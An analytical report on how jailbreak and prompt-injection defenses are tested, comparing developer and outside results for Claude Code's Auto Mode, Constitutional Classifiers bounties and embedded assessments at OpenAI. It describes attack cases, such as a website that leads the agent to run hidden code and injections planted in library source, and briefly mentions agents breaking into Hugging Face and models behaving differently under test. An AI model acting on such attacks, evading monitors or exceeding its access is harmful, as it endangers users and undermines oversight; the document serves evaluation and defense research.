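GAO concluded in its December 2025 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. If skilled testers can eventually break any system, a buyer or regulator learns almost nothing about a particular system from the fact that it was broken. Testers broke both models in the UK institute's comparison, but one took 40 times as much work as the other.

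A verdict of "not broken" often depends on when the testers stopped, so a count of broken systems partly reflects how long they tried. If the institute had limited its expert to one hour per model, it would have reported one model as broken and one as not broken. With a limit of two days, it would have reported both as broken. GAO planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without a feasible result, and FAR.AI stopped after 1,500 attacks.

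Most image defenses claimed that no attacker within stated limits could succeed, and a yes-or-no verdict still makes sense for that kind of claim. If a company claims only that its safeguards make misuse slow and costly, a failed attack supports the claim only up to the level of effort the testers put in.

A test result can also go out of date quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. The harm a jailbreak can do depends on how hard it was to find, how long it keeps working, and how many people learn of it.

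### Money, hours and skill

Testers can measure the difficulty of an attack by the money, working time, or skill it requires. Each measure matters to different attackers, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Money is the natural measure for attacks that a program can run unattended, and testers can compare models directly by running the same program on each. The sums are only a small barrier to misuse, though, and even $14,200 would not stop an organized group that wanted help with a serious attack. FAR.AI's figures cover only what the companies charge for running the model, and they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without it would have to collect the techniques, write the software and judge which answers are any good.

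The dollar figures also leave out the risk of getting caught. Trying 330 combinations on eight requests each means sending more than 2,600 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A developer that watches for such behavior could suspend the account long before the search ends. For the best-defended models, this risk may be a bigger obstacle than the cost, but FAR.AI did not measure it. GAO's experience is only slight evidence that developers would act in time. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account, but only after the testing had finished.

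Hours of expert work are a better measure of how hard it is to invent a new attack, since a skilled person's time is harder to buy than computing. Seven hours is still only a working day, which would discourage someone idly curious but not an expert with a serious purpose. Only the first attacker has to spend that time, because anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it for others to use until the developer fixes the problem. The ten-minute break in the UK institute's comparison was quick because the weakness was already public.

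The hours reported in different studies measure different things, so they don't show which safeguards are stronger. The UK institute timed the search for a jailbreak that works across many requests. GAO's figure of less than 12 hours is the time each platform took to produce an attack plan for one scenario.

The skill required is probably the most important measure for attacks by individuals, because far more people lack expertise than have it. A safeguard that stops novices and only delays experts would still prevent a lot of misuse. The UK institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but gives no measurement. GAO's investigators only posed as novices, and they began with prompts from specialist sources. None of these tests shows how long a real novice would take.

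FAR.AI's results show that someone who knows which techniques tend to work could break Grok or Gemini for much less than the published prices. Only 6.3 per cent of random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of those the expert chose. For Gemini, the share rose from 1.8 to 46 per cent. Both approaches did best in the same domains, so the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random attacks had also exposed. Neither approach produced a universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT.

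None of these measures shows how useful a jailbroken answer is to the attacker. The UK institute warns that its compliance figures do not measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Timm and colleagues did not check accuracy either, though they cite research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models' answers worse. A jailbreak is also more useful when the model is more capable. In one of the UK institute's experiments, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for a virology task if they used leading AI models than if they had only the internet. Timm and colleagues also cite the institute's 2026 evaluation of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as evidence of what safeguards now have to contain.

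An attacker can also choose which system to attack. If several models can give the same dangerous help, public safety depends on how hard the weakest is to break. Someone Claude refuses can turn to Grok, so Claude's strong safeguards protect the public mainly by blocking help that products with weaker safeguards can't give. Strong safeguards matter most when the best-defended model is also the most capable.

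That protection is temporary. The UK institute calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and others can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute cites estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones in 2025. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, an attacker can remove its refusals instead of jailbreaking the better-defended product.

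## Developers' figures beside outside figures

Developers and outsiders sometimes publish very different safety figures for the same product. The figures contradict each other only if they describe the same version of the system and the same kind of attacker. If the version or the attacker differs, the developer's figure may be correct but support a much narrower claim than readers assume.

### Claude Code's Auto Mode

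Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. It reads files and web pages, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In its older default mode, it asked permission before many of these actions. Auto Mode drops most of these requests and relies on two automatic checks. As Anthropic describes them, a scanner checks what the agent reads and adds a warning when text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, and a classifier checks what the agent does and blocks dangerous actions.

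On August 7, 2026, a week before Auto Mode became the default on most individual and team plans, Anthropic published its safety evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The evidence included a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused the user irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode.

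Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published a very different result on August 26. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he asked the agent to summarize a website he controlled, and in most runs it ran his code on the user's computer. Every step looked like a sensible way to finish the task. Claude refused to run a program he had supplied, but the replacement it wrote set off his hidden code.

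Rehberger ran three versions of the attack five times each and reported success rates of 60 to 80 per cent. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four successes. Ten successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 38 to 88 per cent, so the estimate is imprecise but well above zero.

Both attackers controlled material that the agent would read, but they prepared differently. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the newer models being tested. Rehberger built his attack for Opus 5 in Auto Mode. The commissioned test therefore measured how often attacks made for one model work on its successors, which may well be hardly ever, but not what happens when an attacker prepares for the product that people actually use.

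The zero is also very weak evidence of how well Auto Mode itself works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it, leaving it almost nothing to stop. With no permission checks or extra safeguards, the same attacks succeeded against these models 0.09 per cent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models as the zero, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

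The effective sample is smaller than 720 attempts, because the ten runs of each scenario are not independent tests. If each scenario is counted once, a result with no successes shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 4 per cent of similar scenarios would succeed.

The two results may not be comparable, because Rehberger's attack may not be prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) covered the attack on his blog, then accepted a reader's correction that the model never follows malicious instructions from the website. Willison called it a "confused environment attack" instead. On a strict definition of prompt injection, Rehberger did not refute the claim that the 720 attempts support. He did show a weakness in Auto Mode, since Anthropic describes its classifier as blocking harmful actions, whatever leads the agent to attempt them. In a few of his runs, Claude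 detected the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but Auto Mode made things worse by blocking the command.

Another outside result matches the commissioned test more closely. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes prompt injections scattered through the source code of a software library. When a user asks a coding agent to check the library for security flaws, the injections get the agent to run the attacker's code. The attack worked on Claude Code in Auto Mode with several models, including Sonnet 5, one of the three that had scored zero. It also worked on OpenAI's Codex. One working exploit doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that the zero doesn't apply to prompt injection in general.

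Rehberger told Anthropic about his attack. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the company replied that the product was working as designed. Rehberger paraphrased the rest of the reply as saying that Auto Mode is a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic did not answer The Register's request for comment and had made no public response when The Next Web's article appeared.

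That reply is consistent with the August 7 article, which warned that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. It is less consistent with some employees' public statements. Cat Wu of Anthropic, in an on-stage conversation that Willison quotes, said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Rehberger notes that Boris Cherny, also of Anthropic, posted that layered defenses could bring prompt injection on unseen attacks down to approximately zero. "Unseen" is accurate here, but a reader could easily take it to include attacks that have not been designed yet. The number was sound for the test that produced it, but people overstated it when they summarized it.

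Anthropic had also published less flattering figures. It hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Auto Mode missed 11 per cent of these commands. Separately, the safety organization Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. The second figure was based partly on attacks that Apollo had kept back.

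| Test of Auto Mode | Tester | Share missed or successful |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions in real use, earlier version | Anthropic | 17% |
| One dangerous command per session | Anthropic, with a research vendor | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks in coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 12%, then 7% |
| 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten runs each | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 0% |
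| Targeted attack on Opus 5, three versions | Rehberger | 10 of 15 |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) reports a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17 per cent in the first row, partly because the agent could make changes by editing files, which the classifier did not monitor. The two rates don't conflict, because the outside evaluation used 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent was allowed to touch, while Anthropic's figure came from ordinary use. But the unmonitored file edits are a real gap whatever the mix of tasks.

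Anthropic's main argument for Auto Mode was that it is safer than asking the user, and Rehberger's attack does not refute that. Auto Mode stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers stopped only 13.6 per cent. In real use, people approve 97 per cent of permission requests, so a typical user would probably have approved Rehberger's harmless-looking steps too. The testers' figure may be too low, however, because they worked in a staged environment with none of their own files at risk.

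The commissioned test was also a reasonable way to compare products. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex's equivalent of Auto Mode, in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83 per cent). Nobody had tuned the attacks to either model, so they gave Claude no obvious advantage. A fair comparison requires using the same attacks on each product, but that also makes the test a weak measure of security.

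### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested an earlier defense, Constitutional Classifiers, much harder by paying strangers to break it. These filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, and they check a user's messages and a chatbot's replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution.

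Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report the first round in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, and about 183 of them actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could try again after learning which answers had passed. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks (range 3,200 to 7,400), and Anthropic paid out $95,000. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten questions.

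The prototype survived months of human attack, but it was impractical because it would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. At that point, they had tested it only with a static set of automatically generated jailbreaks, whose success rate fell from 86 per cent without the filters to 4.4 per cent with them.

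Sharma and colleagues also had to decide what counted as a break. One report seemed to answer all ten questions because of a programming error that let the chatbot keep writing for up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the filter had flagged its answer. They excluded it because the fault was not in the classifiers. The exclusion is fair in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker would still have had the answers. Other judgments made the system look weaker than it was. The grader compared each answer with a list of expected details, so attackers could score well with very long answers full of loosely related material.

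In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same figures, but HackerOne was Anthropic's partner in the challenge, so this is hardly an independent check.

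The public break doesn't make the earlier claim false, because the questions and the system had changed. But anyone who took "over 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" as a forecast for later versions would have been wrong within days. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in a product it could have patched them and investigated suspicious users.

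Anthropic kept running bounties on later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. An attack counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets detailed answers to at least six of eight questions. The last column shows how many attacks got detailed answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
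|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability but, according to Cunningham and colleagues, no universal jailbreak. That last claim depends on a stricter standard than the one elsewhere in the paper, where they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. An attack that gets answers to six of eight questions meets that definition, and would also have reached FAR.AI's 75 per cent leaderboard cutoff.

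The evidence that the final version is harder to break than its predecessors is weaker than the falling rates suggest. At the rate for the two-filter system above it in the table, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about half the time by chance. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time. There is much stronger evidence that the final version costs about a fortieth as much to run as the single filter and refuses only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

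None of the 569,000 attempts in the bounty on the two-filter system got it to answer all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version is a different system, and the same jailbreaks may not work on it. But it faced only about a third as many attempts, and the earlier bounty had missed attacks that more skilled people could find, so its clean record is weak evidence of how it would fare against those experts.

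Anthropic deserves credit for making claims specific enough for others to refute and for publishing the refutations. It wrote the questions, set the thresholds and decided which jailbreaks qualified, but the papers state those choices, so readers can recount the results under different ones.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A competitor counts as a third-party tester, but it has an interest in finding faults.

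OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. But it also reported that the Claude models did best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, and that they matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best models at keeping a secret password or phrase. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

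The favorable findings are the most persuasive, because neither company gained anything by praising a competitor. OpenAI wrote that its internal tests had also shown reasoning models like o3 to be robust, so the developer's view and the outside view agreed. They also agreed on weaknesses, as OpenAI said Anthropic's findings on cooperation with misuse broadly matched problems OpenAI was already working on.

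The exercise also showed how easily a test can favor one side by accident. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had written to trip up OpenAI's own models, so it considered Claude's good results unsurprising. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude appeared to do worse than o3, but the two were about level once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

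The exchange compared how the two companies' underlying models tend to behave, rather than testing their finished products. Each company had relaxed some of the safeguards outside its own models so that the tests could run, so the results don't show whether Constitutional Classifiers or OpenAI's filters work as claimed. OpenAI also warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

### Commercial interest and lack of skill

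A company that publishes a flattering safety figure might be protecting its sales, or it might have failed to find the attack that works. The record on image classifiers shows that the second explanation is often enough. University researchers with no product to sell repeatedly overstated how well their defenses worked, even after trying adaptive attacks. Academics do still have an incentive to report success, since a defense that fails is hard to publish.

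In the 2025 audit of language-model defenses, the commercial filters Model Armor and PromptGuard failed about as badly as the academic defenses. Two filters are too few to show whether commercial defenses are worse in general, and a fair comparison would also need to check each developer's original claim against the outside result.

Medicine has much better evidence on how sponsorship affects results, because companies and independent bodies often test the same kinds of drug. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favorable results 27 per cent more often and favorable conclusions 34 per cent more often. For example, if 60 per cent of the other studies reported favorable results, about 76 per cent of the sponsored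 ones would.

Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks of quality, such as whether patients were properly assigned to groups at random, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90 per cent of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favored the sponsor's drug. Companies may sponsor better drugs, but that can't explain this pattern, because the drugs can't all be better than one another.

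A sponsor can produce this pattern without falsifying anything, by choosing a weak dose of the rival drug or a measure on which its own drug does well. It can also leave bad results unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's records. The regulator had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive.

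AI developers make similar choices when they decide which attacks to commission, which rival to include, how many successes make a jailbreak universal and which figure to put in the headline. Anthropic's table of results for Auto Mode would have looked different with the 11 per cent miss rate at the top. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain how the company tested prompt injection, since Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the image audits of 2017 to 2020, contributed to the August 7 article. Commercial interest could explain it, but so could the fact that a fixed set of attacks is cheaper than a tailored one and allows a comparison with Codex.

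The size of the sponsorship effect in medicine doesn't carry over to AI defenses. A drug trial measures an average over patients, who are not trying to make the drug fail, while a security test is a search for the worst case. A weak search can miss nearly every successful attack, so a developer's figure can be much further off than a drug company's, whether or not the error is honest. Where almost every claim is already somewhat overstated, as in the AutoAttack results, commercial interest can hardly make overstatement more common, but it could still make the overstatements larger.

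Outsiders can also check an AI product much faster than a drug. Rehberger used a product anyone could buy and published his attack twelve days after Auto Mode became the default, while repeating a drug trial takes years and a lot of money. A company that exaggerates the security of a public product therefore risks a quick and embarrassing correction.

Unpublished results are easier to track in medicine than in AI. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because companies had to register them with the regulator before starting. AI companies generally have no such duty for the safety tests they run or commission, so a reader who sees one favorable result can't tell how many other tests there were.

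## How strong and how independent outside testing is

Outside testers have corrected many developers' figures, but their tests can also be weak, and they have interests of their own. The value of a result depends on how likely the test was to find a flaw and how freely the testers could report it.

### What makes a test likely to find a flaw

Testers' chance of breaking a defense depends partly on how long they have. Suppose experts need 40 hours on average to break a certain defense, and their chance of succeeding in the next hour stays the same however long they have already tried. Their chance of breaking it within t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/40), which is 18 per cent for an eight-hour day, 63 per cent for a 40-hour week and 95 per cent for three 40-hour weeks. A report of no jailbreaks is therefore much stronger evidence that the defense is hard to break after three weeks of testing than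 after a day.

Skilled testers need less time. Attacks on Grok by FAR.AI's expert, for example, worked far more often than random ones. Knowing a defense's design also helps, as it did against MELON. Freedom to adapt can be enough to determine whether an attack works. GAO's investigators succeeded only after they stopped using prewritten prompts.

Testers are usually short of at least one of time, computing power, access or expertise. France's national institute for AI evaluation, in a post summarized by the UK's AI Security Institute, advises evaluators in this position to first work out which decision their test should inform.

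Until recently, outside testers often got only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. Companies use new models internally long before releasing them, so the most serious harm may happen before release. Many risks depend on the monitors and procedures around a model, which a tester who has only the model can't examine. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently. The first two reasons apply mainly to models that misbehave without an attacker. A jailbreak tester loses less by waiting for the finished product, because that is what most attackers will target.

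### Who grants access, who pays and who may publish

The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it reached new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

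Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow it to test in classified settings. These conditions are suitable for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But testing a model without safeguards can't show whether the safeguards work, and the public can't check classified results. The announcement of the agreements includes no commitment to publish findings.

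The best-documented terms for private testers come from a program at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations would work inside the company: Apollo Research; METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings. They will mostly examine whether models misbehave without being prompted to and whether OpenAI would notice, so their reports may include little about jailbreaks. But anyone who wanted to test jailbreak defenses from the inside would have to negotiate the same kinds of terms.

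Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of one outside assessment. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one internal-only model, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it can report what access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

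This counts as a third-party test in terms of funding. Who controls it is less clear, because Transluce writes the report but OpenAI decides what evidence Transluce can collect and how much of it the public sees.

Apollo Research agreed to similar terms for a longer project, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which plans for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI. According to text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

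Critics had expected more, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to work more closely with the organizations, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list.

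Apollo's head of research said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But if Apollo sees only that part and finds nothing wrong, its result will be weak evidence about OpenAI's models in general.

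METR's experience has been more mixed. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice when the data proved too limited. They state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those noted in the report. For an earlier evaluation, METR disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had not changed any conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to mistake the arrangement for robust formal oversight.

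Developers may also ask assessors to delay publishing their findings. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible when publication would give attackers a working method, but readers may first hear of a flaw when the company can already say it has fixed it.

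Testers withhold some information by choice. In another post summarized by the AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that testers should be open about an evaluation's purpose and method but keep dangerous test questions and jailbreak details private. Publishing them could help attackers, and developers could train their models on the questions, which would spoil the test.

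### Testers' own interests

Some testers have a reason to go easy on a developer. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027 but hasn't settled the terms with OpenAI, so a harsh first report could put that access at risk. There is no sign that Transluce will hold back, and Apollo complained publicly during its own pilot, but any tester that needs a developer's permission has to consider that risk.

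Goodfire has the least independent role of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but assessing a possible buyer is still awkward. OpenAI's announcement includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods.

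Other testers gain by finding a flaw. Researchers can publish a successful attack more easily than a failed one, and a security company such as Swept AI can use a successful attack to sell its services. Apollo's website promotes its monitoring tool, Watcher, so Apollo may benefit if its reports persuade companies that they need better monitoring. Even a nonprofit can choose the more striking number, as FAR.AI did when it announced its leaderboard.

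Government bodies have mixed interests too. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact within the US government, and one purpose of its agreements is to inform the government about international AI competition. CAISI may therefore be reluctant to embarrass a leading American company.

A conflict of interest matters less when others can repeat the test. Rehberger might have enjoyed embarrassing Anthropic, but anyone with a copy of Claude Code could try his attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat an embedded assessment of an internal model, so readers have to rely much more on the testers' honesty and their freedom to report problems.

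### Weak attacks and faulty scoring

An independent laboratory that ran only AgentDojo's fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini could honestly have reported a perfect score, even though the adaptive search usually succeeded against the model. Readers might have trusted that score more than the developer's own.

Scoring errors can instead make a strong system look weak. A grader with the same error rates as FAR.AI's would miss 24 per cent of real jailbreaks and wrongly flag 2 per cent of other answers. If it scored 10,000 answers from a well-defended system, 100 of them harmful, it would catch 76 of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 198 of the other 9,900. The tester would report 274 successful attacks, nearly three times the true number, and 72 per cent of them would be false.

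The same grader's errors would matter little in a test of a weak system. If 5,000 of the 10,000 answers were harmful, the grader would flag 3,900, only 100 of them wrongly. A small rate of false alarms therefore distorts the results most for the best-defended systems, which are also the ones where a handful of successes makes news. Testers can reduce the problem by reading every flagged answer, as Nasr and colleagues did, or by requiring an attack to work on many requests. With FAR.AI's cutoff of 54 requests out of 72, scattered grading errors alone are very unlikely to make an attack count as a universal jailbreak, although a grader that always misreads the same kind of answer could still have that effect.

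An answer on a dangerous subject can also be a false alarm if it is useless to an attacker. A model may agree to help and write a confident page but get the chemistry wrong. Checking this requires an expert in the subject, and few jailbreak studies consult one.

### OpenAI and the study of ten chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful online content, worked with CNN on a 2026 study of ten popular chatbots, including ChatGPT. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tested the chatbots in 18 scenarios. Eight would help plan violent attacks. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers. OpenAI objected to the study's method.

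Readers have good grounds to question how any such study counts help. Someone planning an attack might ask for a building's address or a map of the area, but so might a visitor. If graders treat a correct address as assistance, a count of "eight out of ten" can include both chatbots that give only addresses and chatbots that explain how to build a weapon. CCDH, which campaigns on the subject, and CNN, which reports news, also had reason to prefer a striking result.

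But information that is harmless to a visitor can be dangerous in a conversation about an attack, and safeguards should account for that context. GAO raised a similar concern about chatbots that assemble public facts into a plan. Lenient scoring also can't easily explain why the chatbots differed so much. A loose definition of "help" should have raised the count for all ten, yet two of them mostly refused. Those two might refuse more requests of every kind, though, and a study made up entirely of violent scenarios wouldn't show that.

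The study is therefore better evidence that most of these chatbots failed to recognize or act on a warning sign than that they would make an attack much easier. OpenAI's objection is stronger against the second conclusion. Outside experts could settle much of the dispute by separately grading whether the chatbot should have stopped in each of the same conversations and whether its answer gave an attacker anything useful.

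### What developers do better

Developers' staff can inspect a model's parameters, change a filter to see what gets through, and start testing months before release, all without negotiating for access. They can also test every new version, while an outside result may soon be out of date.

Developers also see how people use their products. For example, only Anthropic could have measured how many dangerous actions an early version of Auto Mode missed in ordinary use. Developers can also pay for tests on a scale that few outsiders could match. The four systems in Anthropic's later bounties faced nearly 1.7 million attempts between them.

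The companies mostly present outside testing as an addition to their own testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says it can confirm a developer's claims, apply an independent method and supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI calls outside assessment a protection against "self-confirmation". This division of labor is reasonable because outsiders can rarely test as widely as a developer but don't share its assumptions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of deep access.

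### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest AI developers, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. Developers must report serious incidents and publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and manage severe risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and deadlines for California and New York.

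| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Annual, from January 1, 2028 |

Advocates also wanted the California and New York laws to require audits, but neither final law did, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

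Illinois auditors will have better access than most outside testers have today. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, though it can impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

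But the auditor judges whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework, which is different from trying to break the developer's defenses. If a developer promises to run a certain jailbreak test and runs it, an auditor might find full compliance even though the test is too weak to find anything. How much an audit reveals will depend heavily on how demanding a framework the developer writes.

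The developer also hires the auditor, so the audit is a commissioned test, even though the law calls the auditor an independent third party. The ban on financial interests helps, but an auditor may still want the developer to hire it again.

### Proposals for stronger outside testing

The most ambitious proposal of 2026 was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic pledged to do this before Altman did, and Apollo argues that outside testing can't be meaningful without it. Apollo does this kind of work, so it stands to benefit from the idea, but its argument about finding problems before release is sound.

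Security is a serious objection to outside testing, since each outsider with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another possible way to steal it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. The risk of theft is a good reason to have evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as OpenAI does, but a much weaker reason to refuse them access.

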